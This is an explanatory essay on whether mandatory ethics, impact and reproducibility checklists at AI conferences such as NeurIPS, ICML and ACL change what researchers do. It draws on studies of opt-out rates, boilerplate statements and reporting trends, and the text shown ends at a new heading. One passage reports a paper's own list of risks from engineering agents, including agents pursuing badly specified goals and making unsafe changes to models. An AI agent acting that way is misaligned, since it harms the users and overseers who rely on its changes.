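# Do mandatory risk and ethics checklists at AI venues change what researchers do?

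## What AI venues ask of authors, and how asking could change research

A risk and ethics checklist is a form that authors complete when they submit a paper to an artificial intelligence conference. They state whether others could reproduce their results, how they treated the people and data they studied, and whether the paper discusses harm that the work might do. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, began asking authors about reproducibility in 2019 and about the possible harms of their research a year later. Other conferences followed. The organisers wanted to influence how people do research as well as how they describe it. It is hard to tell from the papers alone whether they have succeeded, because authors can fill in the form without thinking about the questions, and even those who think about them at length may not change their projects.

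### How a paper gets into a conference

A machine learning researcher's standing rests mostly on papers at a handful of annual conferences, rather than on journal articles as in biology or economics. These conferences include NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and the meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which cover software that handles human language. Acceptance counts towards jobs and promotion, so the people who decide on papers have some influence over what researchers do. In Quartz's 2020 article *Computer scientists will enforce rules for AI ethics*, the computational linguist Emily Bender said there was "just about no buffer" between conferences and real life, since industry laboratories write much of the work and start-ups can use the released code.

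Authors submit a PDF without their names on it. The organisers assign it to several reviewers, who often have their own papers under review. The ICML (2026) timetable gave reviewers four weeks to write their reports. The authors then reply, and an area chair, a researcher in charge of a batch of papers, leads a discussion, writes a summary and recommends acceptance or rejection. ICML (2026) tells area chairs that each paper needs at least three good reviews. Senior area chairs compare the recommendations, and the program chairs, who run the scientific side of the conference, make the final decision. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that ICML rejected 497 papers that year because their authors had broken its rules on using AI in peer review. This was roughly 2% of submissions, which puts the total near 25,000. Reviewers have limited attention to give to questions about social harm because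 they must also assess the proofs and experiments.

Authors can also release their work without passing review. NeurIPS and other venues let them post a paper online before anyone has reviewed it. If the venue then rejects the paper, the authors lose a line on their CV, but the paper, code and model stay wherever the authors have put them.

### From a blog post to a compulsory form

In March 2018 a group from the Future of Computing Academy, part of the Association for Computing Machinery, posted a proposal that they reissued three years later as the paper *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). They objected that computer scientists wrote only about the benefits of their work, like doctors who describe a treatment and ignore its side effects. They argued that reviewers should require papers and grant proposals to consider all reasonable impacts, good and bad, and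 to support the discussion with citations. They suggested press coverage as a first test of "reasonable", so that authors should address any relevant harm the media had reported widely.

Hecht and colleagues hoped that having to admit harms would lead researchers to change their projects. For example, a researcher might design a new system for crowdwork, in which many people do small online tasks for pay. Such systems tend to push wages down. A researcher who had to admit this would ideally redesign the system to prevent it, or say what law or technology would have to accompany it. The proposal would still have allowed papers whose harms outweighed their benefits to be published, but it called for employers to hold a record of harmful projects against a researcher, as they would plagiarism. A conference cannot impose that sanction, so a conference rule has only part of the force the proposal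 relied on.

The first NeurIPS checklist addressed a different problem, which was that researchers often failed to reproduce one another's results. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes how the 2019 organisers responded with a code-sharing policy, a challenge to reproduce papers, and the checklist, which drew heavily on one from the journal *Nature*.

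NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) introduced the impact statement, which required authors to discuss the "ethical aspects and future societal consequences" of their work, both positive and negative. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) said that reviewers had to check whether the statement was adequate, but that no paper would be rejected solely because of it. If their work was very theoretical, authors could declare the statement not applicable, and the organisers supplied a sentence for doing so: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". The program chairs could still reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. The computer scientist Michael Littman, quoted in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), expected norms for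 the statements to form "over the next several conferences".

For 2021, the NeurIPS program chairs replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to write about it. The chairs combined reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact in a single list and built it into the paper template so that authors would see the questions while writing. The question on harm in NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021) was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could put this discussion anywhere in the paper. The chairs raised the page limit from eight pages to nine, but the discussion now counted against it and so took space that could have gone to results.

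Language-processing conferences adopted the checklist format. The organisers of NAACL 2022, the meeting of the ACL's North American chapter, based their *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* largely on the NeurIPS list. ACL Rolling Review, the shared system that handles submissions to ACL conferences, still uses a version of it. ICML uses prose impact statements instead, and refers authors to a policy on them in its author instructions (ICML, 2026).

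### The rules in 2026

The paper template that NeurIPS (2026) supplies ends in a checklist of sixteen questions. Authors answer Yes, No or N/A and add a sentence or two of justification, even for N/A. Reviewers see the answers, and the conference publishes the final version with the paper. Most of the list concerns claims, proofs, experiments and data. On harm, authors must state:

- under "Broader impacts", whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts";
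- under "Safeguards", whether it describes the precautions the team took in releasing any data or models that people could easily misuse, such as language models and image generators;
- under "Institutional review board (IRB) approvals", whether it describes "potential risks incurred by study participants", whether the participants knew of them, and whether an IRB, the committee that must approve research on human participants before it starts, gave its approval.

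The guidance under the broader-impacts question narrows it a good deal, asking authors to point out a harm only where their work leads directly to it. Someone who improves the quality of image generators can fairly mention deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of people. Someone who finds a faster general method for training neural networks need not mention them, even though others could use the method to train the same generators. In much basic research, authors can therefore easily avoid naming a harm.

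All of these questions concern what is in the paper. A team that released a risky model with no safeguards could complete the form correctly by truthfully answering No, although the guidance urges safeguards for such models. The rules on conduct are in a separate Code of Ethics. In its handbook for the main track, NeurIPS (2026) requires researchers to pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage and to follow their institution's procedures for human participants, and it refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. In one checklist question, authors declare whether their research conforms to the code "in every respect".

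NeurIPS desk-rejects papers that omit the checklist, meaning it rejects them without full review. Answering No to a checklist question is generally not grounds for rejection if the author justifies the answer. However, NeurIPS warns authors in the checklist template that reviewers will view a No unfavorably when the question is whether the abstract matches the results or whether others could reproduce the experiments. The template has no such warning for the question about broader impacts.

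ACL Rolling Review asks authors, "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" Answering No is not in itself grounds for rejection, but authors who systematically leave out section numbers and justifications face desk rejection. Its submission rules make a separate section on ethical considerations optional. In *Research Ethics*, ICML expects authors to make a "reasonable effort" to identify risks tied directly to the method, the application or the data, but does not require them to cover speculative uses of general-purpose methods in full.

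The leniency is deliberate. The NeurIPS chairs wanted reviewers to reward candour, and authors who feared rejection would have good reason to hide a problem. As a result, papers are penalised for a missing form but seldom for a poor answer.

### What a question could change, and by what route

Suppose a team has trained a model that produces realistic faces, and a checklist asks whether the paper discusses broader impacts. Writing Yes and giving a section number is *answering*. If the question leads the team to add a paragraph on impersonation and fraud, it has changed the *reporting*. If it prompts someone on the team to bring up a misuse the others had not considered, it has affected *thought*. If it leads the team to keep the model to itself, release it with a detector, or choose a different project next time, it has changed *conduct*, the outcome that matters most to people outside the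 field.

Any of these can occur without the others. An author who pasted in the ready-made sentence of 2020 reported something, perhaps without thinking about it. A team may think hard, decide that the benefits outweigh the risks, and continue as planned. A team that abandons a project because of its risks never submits the paper, so the largest effect a requirement could have would not show up in the proceedings.

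A checklist can change research most directly by changing how authors think about their work. ACL Rolling Review urges authors to read its checklist early because "it likely will positively influence the way you do your research". This can happen even if nobody reads the answers. However, first-time authors may not see the checklist until their experiments are over. People who submit every year already know the questions, so the checklist could affect their next project.

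The statements could also work through their readers. Once a harm is in print, other researchers can build defences and legislators can prepare. Reputation may also matter. Hecht told Quartz that having to present work with visible negative impacts "over and over again" would affect people's decisions. That requires informative statements that somebody reads.

Reviewers could also act on the answers. The form described in NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) asks them to judge whether authors have adequately addressed limitations and negative societal impact, and a satisfied reviewer need only enter "yes". The two highest overall scores require that no ethical consideration remains unaddressed. The checklist's weight in these judgments is less clear. The 2026 template tells authors that reviewers will be asked to use it as one factor in their evaluation, but the 2026 handbook is less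 firm, telling reviewers to "feel free" to use it.

The remaining way a checklist could change research is through the threat of a penalty. Under the current rules, this threat should be very effective at getting authors to complete the checklist, since a submission without one is rejected. It can affect how they conduct their research only through the Code of Ethics. Reviewers may flag a suspected violation for an ethics review, and in extreme cases the program chairs may reject the paper.

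### What Prunkl and colleagues predicted

Soon after the first round of impact statements, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, described what requiring such statements might achieve and how the requirement might fail. They identified four possible benefits. Researchers know their own methods, so they could *anticipate* uses and technical risks early. Others could then *act* by working on remedies or making policy before the harm occurred. Regular *reflection* might in time produce a generation of researchers who steer their work towards social benefit. And a body of statements would help *coordination* by showing where the field agrees and disagrees about risks.

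Their list of possible failures is longer. Statements might be uninformative, biased or speculative. Authors might come to resent the task, or conclude that a few sentences can settle the ethics of a project. Readers might feel safer than they should. A separate section might teach researchers to treat ethics as something to tick off at the end. The community might also split along political lines.

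Prunkl and colleagues attributed these failures to ordinary causes. Predicting the effects of a general-purpose technique is hard even for specialists, and few computer scientists are trained to do it. Writing the statement also takes time away from the paper just before a deadline. Employers, especially companies, have reasons to prefer that researchers report small risks rather than embarrassing ones. The group pointed to a precedent, a British pilot study in which nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their projects when applying for a grant. Most applicants wrote about risks such as laboratory safety. Very few mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Some said in interviews that they had felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

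That study also shows that asking early is not enough, although Prunkl and colleagues do criticize the NeurIPS rule for coming late. A conference reviews a project after it is finished, whereas funders and IRBs step in before the work begins.

Hecht and colleagues foresaw "boilerplate", empty stock text that authors reuse from paper to paper, but thought even this was better than no statement. If Prunkl and colleagues are right about false security and trivialisation, boilerplate could be worse than no statement. The answer depends on how boilerplate affects the people who write and read it.

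### What evidence could show an effect

The easiest test is to compare papers from before and after a requirement, but the field was changing at the same time. Submissions to NeurIPS had grown by roughly 40% a year in the five years to 2020, so each year's authors were largely different from the previous year's. A conference without a requirement could serve as a comparison, but such conferences were becoming scarce. By the end of 2021, ACL, the computer-vision conference CVPR and others had set their own ethical expectations (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021).

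Withdrawing a requirement is more revealing, because it shows whether authors discuss harm out of habit or only because they have to. NeurIPS came close to this experiment in 2021, when the chairs dropped the compulsory section. But that same year they also added a checklist question and began to count the discussion against the page limit, so a fall in the number of discussions might reflect either weak conviction or a lack of room.

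Random assignment deals with both difficulties. Organisers would give the checklist to a randomly chosen half of the teams and compare the two halves. Any difference too large to be chance would be due to the checklist. Researchers in medicine and animal science have run trials like this. AI conferences are equipped to run them too, since the NeurIPS program chairs regularly run randomised experiments on peer review. In one, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, had two independent committees review 10% of the submissions to NeurIPS 2021. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and about half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the review process had been rerun. With that much randomness, an author whose paper is rejected will rarely know whether a thin discussion of risk contributed.

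Even a randomised trial would detect changes in reporting far more easily than changes in conduct, because by the time of submission a team has already chosen and carried out its project. To find an effect on conduct, investigators would have to follow the teams for a year or more and record what they released and what they studied next.

Counting completed forms is nearly useless for judging whether checklists change research. Where organisers desk-reject papers without a checklist, practically every paper under review has one, regardless of how much thought its authors gave it. A Yes also doesn't prove that the authors did what they say. At NeurIPS 2019, about 40% of authors reported that they had provided code with their submission. Pineau and colleagues checked these answers against the reviews and could confirm only 71.5% of the claims, even though they accepted a single reviewer's word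 as confirmation. Inattentive reviewers may account for some of the gap. But a reviewer can at least open the file to see whether the code is there, and has no comparable way to check whether an author spent any time thinking about misuse.

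## What authors wrote when an impact statement was compulsory and when it was not

In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to include a "Broader Impact" statement, and a year later it dropped the requirement. Researchers have since reviewed the statements from both years. Their counts show how much of the writing depended on the rule, though not how long teams spent thinking about misuse. They also found a handful of cases in which authors did something about a harm as well as mentioning it.

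### The compulsory year

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers in the NeurIPS 2020 proceedings. To find how many authors had opted out by declaring the statement not applicable, they counted any statement of more than 60 words as an attempt and read the other 361 themselves. By this count, authors had opted out in 185 papers, or 10%.

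Some of the short statements were hard to classify. A few authors implied that the exercise did not apply to them and then mentioned real-world applications. Another wrote only that the method "brings risk". Ashurst and colleagues marked 74 statements as ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opt-outs. The opt-out rate would have been 7% if they had counted none of the 74 and 11% if they had counted all of them, so these cases make little difference. The 60-word rule matters more, because some authors filled long statements with the effects on their own technical field, or with reproducibility, and did not discuss effects on society.

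Opt-out rates varied far more by a paper's subject than by where its authors worked. In theory, 25% of papers opted out, as did 24% in optimization, compared with 2% of papers on applications and 1% on the social aspects of machine learning. The rate was 11% for purely academic teams and 7% for purely industrial ones, but the industrial figure is based on eight papers that opted out. The rates for North America, Europe and Asia were all between 9% and 12%.

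Theorists could skip the impact statement, but three quarters of them wrote something. Ashurst and colleagues take this as a sign that authors used the chance to reflect. Authors may also have been cautious, since reviewers would read the statement and writing a few sentences to avoid possible objections takes little effort.

Most statements were short, with a mean of 169 words, or about seven sentences, and a median of 138. The example NeurIPS had pointed authors to was longer, at 191 words. Statements in health papers averaged 265 words and those in computational biology papers 255. Statements in computer vision, the field that produces face recognition, averaged 166 words, slightly below the overall mean.

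Impact statements in language processing papers averaged 340 words, mostly because of one paper. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced the language model GPT-3, had a 4,337-word statement on misuse, fairness and energy use. Without it, the average drops to 223. The paper is the best example of what defenders of the requirement hoped for. Some of its authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis, and it credited people by name for analysing threats and fairness. It also won one of that year's best paper awards, so discussing its risks at length evidently did not hurt it with the judges. But a company that assigns staff to threat analysis would probably have done the analysis without the rule, which may have helped mainly by exempting the statement from the page limit.

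At the other extreme, several authors wrote "Not applicable" and nothing else. Both they and OpenAI had complied.

### What the statements of 2020 contained

Authors wrote more often about benefits than about harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and excluded any that followed a negation. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". The gap was proportionally wider between "strength" (1.3) and "limitation" (0.6), and only 37% of statements contained any synonym of "limitation".

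Ashurst and colleagues rightly call the measure a crude proxy. An author who writes that a method could help doctors find tumours describes a benefit without using any word on the list. Authors can describe harms in the same indirect way, so it is hard to say whether the true imbalance is larger or smaller than the count suggests.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 statements and sorted their contents into themes. Some of these concerned how authors described consequences: their *valence* (whether they were presented as good or bad), *specificity* (how precisely they were described) and *uncertainty* (how sure the authors were that they would happen). The findings on valence agree with the word count. Some authors left out negative consequences, some stated that there were none, and some mentioned them only briefly.

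People who want to use impact statements need them to be specific above all. Prunkl and colleagues hoped that readers would act on published warnings, but to do that, they must know which use of which method might hurt whom. A sentence about "privacy concerns" fits almost any paper that involves personal data, so readers learn nothing more from seeing it repeated in other papers.

The same few topics recurred. In Nanayakkara and colleagues' sample, 24% of statements dealt with bias, 21% with robustness and reliability, 19% with privacy, 10% with the environment, 10% with interpretability (whether people can understand how a system reaches its outputs) and 6% with labour. Ashurst and colleagues found a similar pattern in the full set of statements, where the word "privacy" occurs 403 times and "surveillance" 79 times.

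This list may reflect which risks the field already recognises and which it neglects, or authors who were short of time may have picked the topics that everyone was talking about. The frequencies are consistent with both explanations. Under the first, the list could be considered a success, because it provides the benefit that Prunkl and colleagues had called coordination. The low figure for labour would then point to a neglected risk, given that Hecht and colleagues' own example was falling pay among crowdworkers.

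The organisers are partly to blame for thin statements, because they gave authors little guidance. Research funders often require a section on "broader impacts" too, and applicants use it to advertise the benefits of their work, so authors may have assumed that NeurIPS wanted the same. Others read the requirement narrowly. One team considered only impacts within about the next six months, and another only those that its paper newly introduced. Some addressed the template's four bullet points one by one. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that a single year with so little guidance could not show what such a requirement might achieve. They also noted that authors had few incentives to engage deeply, and cited a survey in which just under half the authors had spent less than an hour on the statement.

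### When the statement became optional

For the 2021 conference, NeurIPS encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts but no longer required a statement. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) found such discussions in 768 accepted papers, or 32.9%. Because authors could now put them anywhere, the group used a program to search each paper and its PDF appendices for five phrases: "broader impact", "societal impact", "broad impact", "social impact" and "negative impact".

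| | NeurIPS 2020 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Separate statement compulsory | Discussion encouraged; checklist asks about it |
| Impacts in question | Positive and negative | Negative |
| Page limit | Statement exempt | Discussion counts |
| Papers examined | 1,898 | 2,334 |
| Method | Ashurst and colleagues: over 60 words, or judged by hand | Liu and colleagues: search for five phrases |
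| Papers with a statement | 90% | 32.9% |
| Median length | 138 words | 113 words (main text only) |

Subtracting one percentage from the other does not give the effect of the rule, because the two groups counted different things. Ashurst and colleagues left out authors who had written only that the statement did not apply, whereas Liu and colleagues included them if they used one of the search phrases. In a sample of 231 of the 2021 statements, 18 (7.8%) contained a claim that theoretical work has no societal impact, and many of these would probably have counted as opt-outs a year earlier. Liu and colleagues' search would have picked out practically all the 2020 papers, including the opt-outs, because the compulsory heading was one of the phrases. By that measure, the share of papers with a statement fell from nearly 100% to 33%.

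The search could also miss papers that discussed "misuse" or "ethical considerations" without using any of the five phrases, or that put the discussion in a zipped appendix. Liu and colleagues read a random dozen of the 1,566 papers that the search had not flagged, and found no discussion of societal impact in any of them. This is reassuring, but a dozen is a small sample. If 22% of those papers did discuss impact, a random dozen would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. The search would then have missed around 345 papers, and the true share for 2021 would be about 48%. The search could also overcount, since engineers use "negative impact" when writing about noisy data.

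Even 48% is far below 90%, so reporting did drop. Theory and optimization together made up only 17% of the 2020 papers, so if the mix was similar in 2021, many people doing more applied work must have stopped reporting too.

The reasons are harder to establish because the page limit and the checklist changed in the same year. Some authors may have lacked room, and others may have felt that answering the checklist question was enough.

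The remaining third of authors discussed societal impact without being required to. That would be a substantial change in two years if hardly anyone did so in 2019, before any requirement, but neither group of researchers examined that year's papers. The new checklist also put some pressure on these authors, because it asked all of them whether they had discussed negative impacts. Michael Littman had expected norms to form over several conferences, but NeurIPS withdrew the rule after one.

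There is a little evidence on later years. *Annotation Practices in Societally Impactful Machine Learning Applications* (Lupșa, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined 49 highly cited NeurIPS papers published since 2020. A clear majority had a dedicated section on broader impact, and Lupșa concluded that the practice had persisted after it became voluntary. However, about 28% of the papers dated from 2020, when the statement was compulsory, which accounts for part of the majority. Selecting by citations also favours prominent work, whose authors have more reason to expect scrutiny. Perhaps the habit survived best among widely read papers, but 49 papers are too few to establish this. Lupșa also noticed that authors who discussed effects on people often left out the datasets behind their systems, even though many harms originate there.

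### Who the authors held responsible

Liu and colleagues read the 231 statements, a 30% random sample of the 768, to see whether authors thought they could do anything about the harms they described. Authors often attributed the harms to how other people might use their work. In 14% of the statements they wrote about malicious users, who might, for instance, make deepfakes with a generative model. In 18% they attributed the harm to someone applying the method in a setting it was not designed for. One team working on video wrote that people could use its approach for purposes "beyond our control".

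Authors also left the problem to other people. Some advised practitioners to be careful, usually without saying about what, and others left the matter to future work. A team working on clustering, which means sorting data into groups, wrote that such methods have known fairness and privacy issues and that they did not expect their own paper to add new ones.

The clustering team was right that a slightly better algorithm does not create the fairness problem, and it would be odd to hold each team responsible for a whole subfield of several hundred papers. But if every team reasons this way, the subfield can keep improving a harmful technique without anyone having to address the harm in any paper. Liu and colleagues suggested that authors state whether each problem is specific to their paper or common to the area, and discuss the specific ones first.

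They also worried that the exercise might backfire, because authors who keep writing that the consequences are beyond their control may come to believe it and feel less responsible than if nobody had asked. This is conjecture, since the group had only the finished texts and no evidence of what authors believed. But it is a specific example of the trivialising of ethics that Prunkl and colleagues feared.

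Authors discussed positive impacts in 36% of the sample, although NeurIPS had asked only about negative ones. The vast majority of them also discussed harms, so few avoided the question. Only two teams claimed that the good outweighed the bad, and one of these offered little more than a belief that "these AI advances will do more good than harm". Most of the statements did not try to compare benefits and harms using evidence of how likely or serious each was.

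The harms also varied widely in severity. Liu and colleagues repeatedly found the same few abuses, chiefly deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, and occasionally biochemical weapons. They recommended that authors think more about well-intentioned users. Someone who deploys a medical model in good faith on patients unlike those in the training data can do a lot of damage, and restricting access to the code would not prevent this, because such a user would qualify for access.

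### Five mitigations

The NeurIPS guidelines asked authors who identified a harm to discuss how to mitigate it. In 26 of the 231 statements (11%), authors proposed a mitigation, and in five (2.2%) they had implemented one.

The proposals varied in how useful they were. A team that planned to use its method with hospitals listed settings that would make it harder for an attacker to recover patients' data, which an engineer could apply directly. Another team recognised that people could use its algorithm to identify members of minorities and discriminate against them. It wrote that users should ensure the method served no purpose with a negative social impact, which gives them no specific steps to follow.

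The five mitigations that authors carried out come closest to showing what researchers did, since the teams had built something as well as written about it. They appear in only 2.2% of the sampled statements. At that rate, about 17 of all 768 statements would describe one, at a conference with 2,334 papers. With only five cases in the sample, the true share of statements could be anywhere from under 1% to about 5%.

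Even these five do not show that the requirement changed anything. Liu and colleagues give the example of a paper on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The researchers named the environmental harm from training as a negative impact and wrote that, to mitigate it, they had proposed an approximation whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the input, rather than with the square of the length as in a standard transformer. Many researchers were trying to reduce this computation because faster models are cheaper and can handle longer texts. The team might well have designed the same algorithm without being asked about the environment, in which case the impact statement only gave them a way to describe an engineering result as an ethical one.

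Crediting the requirement with a change would mean knowing what the team had planned before anyone thought about the statement, or comparing the team with similar ones that weren't asked for a statement. The published text provides neither. The authors in the sample had also chosen to discuss impact in a year when they could have left it out, so they were probably already more concerned about harm than the average author.

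The count may also miss real effects, such as abandoned projects or a decision to withhold a model that a paper mentions only in its experiments section. The true rate at which authors acted could therefore be higher than 2.2%. But anyone who argues that the requirement changed conduct on a large scale has to rely on cases that nobody has documented.

Authors also seem to change their wording more readily than their methods when a reviewer objects to a particular paper. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) followed 446 papers resubmitted after an ethics complaint and found relevant changes to methods or procedures in 17%.

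### ICML's ready-made sentence

In 2024, ICML began requiring authors to include an impact statement, three years after NeurIPS had dropped essentially the same rule. The statement went in a separate section at the end of the paper and did not count toward the page limit. ICML's 2023 guidelines, adapted from the NeurIPS checklist, had asked authors whether they had discussed negative societal impacts, and ICML kept that question for 2024.

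Authors who felt they had little to add could paste in a ready-made statement that their paper aims to advance machine learning and that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

An author who used the stock sentence NeurIPS supplied in 2020 denied that the work had any foreseeable consequence, so a reviewer could prove the author wrong by thinking of one. ICML's stock sentence is almost impossible to contradict, because authors who use it acknowledge that their work has consequences, probably many, and say only that they feel no need to name them. For general-purpose research, this is more honest than the NeurIPS sentence, but it doesn't tell readers what any of the consequences are.

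ICML warned authors to consider whether anything deserves discussion before using the stock text, because their statement "will be apparent if the paper is later flagged for ethics review". A team that used the stock text for a face-recognition system would look careless if the paper were flagged. This gives researchers with risky papers some reason to write more, provided that they expect a reviewer to flag the work.

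ICML's other rules also limit who can fairly use the stock text. Its *Publication Ethics* requires authors whose methods, applications or data carry risks to explain their decisions and possible mitigations. Papers directly connected to human rights, such as work on weapons, should include a thoughtful discussion of the risks. Anyone who uses a dataset containing copyrighted material should address this in the impact statement. Developers train many generative models on text and images from the web, so many ICML authors should not use the stock text unchanged.

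Nobody seems to have published a count of the papers that use this fixed wording, though a computer could search the proceedings for it without much difficulty. The sample would be large, since ICML accepted 6,552 papers in 2026 alone, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

The 10% who opted out at NeurIPS in 2020 are a poor guide to how many ICML authors use the template's ready-made statement. The NeurIPS authors had to find the permission to opt out and act on it, whereas using ICML's text takes no effort because it is already in the paper template. More authors probably use it, though how many more is a guess. The overall share would also be of limited use, because a theorist who leaves the text as it stands is following the rules. The share among papers on subjects such as surveillance or image generation would be more informative, since their authors plainly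 have something to discuss. Ashurst and colleagues' breakdown by subject shows how to measure this, and repeating it for ICML would be the most useful inexpensive study of impact statements that anyone could do now.

### Stock answers without a template

Some authors write boilerplate of their own in their justifications on the NeurIPS checklist. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025), a theoretical paper on the technique behind many image generators, answers Yes to the question on broader impacts. Its justification is that the work is "mostly theoretical" and therefore raises no societal or ethical concern. That may be reasonable for a paper of proofs, but it does little to support a Yes. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a paper on how alike the outputs of language models are, only refers readers to an appendix in its justification.

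A theoretical paper can say something substantive about its potential harms. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) proves limits on what certain models can do and warns that someone might misuse these bounds by citing them to certify a model as reliable for important decisions, instead of testing it on the task in question. The bounds hold only under stated assumptions, and the paper tests them on just one number puzzle. The harm is specific and plausible, follows from the paper's own contribution, and would have been hard for an outsider to spot. Identifying it is the kind of anticipation that Prunkl and colleagues had hoped for.

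*MLE Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do engineering work on recommendation systems, answered No. The team explained in the checklist that the paper discusses benefits but gives no comparably concrete account of the risks, then listed risks including agents that pursue a badly specified goal, unsafe changes to the model, greater use of computing power and unequal effects on different users. They had therefore identified the risks, but put them in the checklist and not in the paper. A search of the main text for impact statements would record a failure here, although a reader of the checklist learns more from this No than from the Yes on diffusion models.

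These are single papers, so they don't show how common each kind of answer is. They do suggest that impact statements for abstract work need not be boilerplate.

### Hullman's proposal

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who took part in both the 2020 and the 2021 readings, thought many of the statements were fairly vacuous because they mentioned privacy or fairness without engaging with anything specialists had written. In a blog post, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), she proposed that authors discuss impacts in the related-work section, where they already compare their paper with earlier research, and cite the critical literature there.

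She had several reasons. Authors have an incentive to say as little as possible about the harms of their own work, while critics do not, so citing a published critique depends less on an author's candour. Few machine learning researchers have training in social questions, but all of them can find and summarise papers. Reviewers would also have a clearer standard. Authors resent the idea of having a paper rejected for inadequate reflection on society, but they accept that a reviewer may object to a missing citation. Many people also write the related-work section early, so they might come across a problem while they can still change the project. Hullman was less convinced that this last effect would be large.

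Nanayakkara, who read a draft, pointed out that the requirement assumes authors are uniquely placed to comment on a system before anyone has deployed it. Hullman granted that they know the technical details best. But she saw a contradiction in saying that the consequences are hard to see and need careful reflection, while expecting people who have never considered them to describe them well. The paper on reasoning in transformers suggests that the assumption and her objection are both partly right. Its authors could see how someone might misread their bounds because they knew the assumptions behind them, and they could not have learned this from any existing critique. But the literature is a much better guide to the effects of surveillance on a neighbourhood than an engineer's imagination is.

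A commenter on the post objected that requiring citations would make matters worse. A vacuous statement now only wastes time, but authors who needed a citation would search frantically for one before the deadline, and later authors would copy it. The first critical paper on a popular technique would collect thousands of citations whatever its quality, and better papers that came later would go unread. The commenter said this already happens with certain critiques from around 2020. Researchers do copy references from one another, so the danger is real, and it weakens Hullman's case that citations would improve what readers learn. It weakens her argument about reviewers less, because a reviewer can at least look up a citation and judge whether it is relevant.

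Hullman suggested testing her idea by comparing statements that authors write as part of the related work with statements they write separately. The commenter asked what evidence there was that the statements had done anything except pad papers, after thousands of hours of work by authors and reviewers, and proposed a more basic experiment. NeurIPS could excuse a random half of its authors from writing a statement and check a year later whether their research was any less ethical. Hullman replied that she did not advocate the statements and saw little value in them as they stood, but had accepted that they would probably remain.

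## Whether reproducibility questions changed reporting and code sharing

A checklist is most likely to work when it asks about reproducibility. Any reader can check whether a paper names the hardware used in its experiments, and authors already know the answer and can add it in one sentence. They may also benefit, because other researchers can build on work that they can rerun. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, found that papers with public code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it, although this may be because strong teams are more likely to share code. Questions about social harm have none of these advantages, and at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, authors answered Yes to them less often than to reproducibility questions. If reproducibility questions changed little, questions about social harm probably didn't change much either.

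### Before and after the NLP checklist

In 2020, conferences on natural language processing (NLP) began asking authors to complete a reproducibility checklist with their submissions. Authors had to answer every item, but only reviewers, not readers, saw the answers, and authors did not have to put any of the information in the paper. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 of these checklists from EMNLP 2020 and the 2021 NAACL, ACL and EMNLP conferences.

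Magnusson and colleagues took their baseline from *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019), which checked 50 randomly chosen EMNLP 2018 papers by hand for each recommended detail. None of the 50 included every detail. Magnusson and colleagues could match ten items to their own data, and for eight of these, rates were higher among accepted papers from 2020 and 2021 than in the 2018 sample. The eight items covered computing efficiency, hyperparameters (settings researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate), summary statistics such as error bars, and performance on validation data, which researchers set aside for tuning a model.

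A chart shows the increases without giving figures, but figures are available for the later rates. Across all submissions, 68% of authors said they had described their computing hardware, 51% that they had given validation performance, 46% the average running time, and 39% the number of hyperparameter settings they had tried. The wording of the questions also mattered. When EMNLP stopped asking for a particular, demanding measure of variation and accepted any summary statistic, Yes answers to that item rose by 27 points in a year.

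The size of the change since 2018 is uncertain because the 2018 rates come from someone checking the papers, while the 2020 rates come from authors' own answers. If authors overstate what their papers contain, the 2020 rates would be higher even if reporting had not changed. The comparison is also biased in the opposite direction, because the 2018 sample included only papers with experiments, to which more of the items apply. With 50 papers, chance alone could put a 2018 rate off by as much as 14 points.

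After this first rise, the rates stayed flat. Leaving aside items whose wording changed and a conference that allowed blank answers, no item differed by more than 6.6 points between conferences, and Magnusson and colleagues concluded that reporting had stagnated. This pattern would be expected if the form reminded forgetful authors and had no effect on the rest. But the first rates came from a hand check and the later ones from self-reports, and that switch would produce the same pattern. Reading 50 papers from EMNLP 2021 the way Dodge and colleagues read theirs would show which explanation is right. Even Smith and Dodge, who helped devise the checklist, call the comparison only potential evidence of an improvement.

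### Yes answers and acceptance

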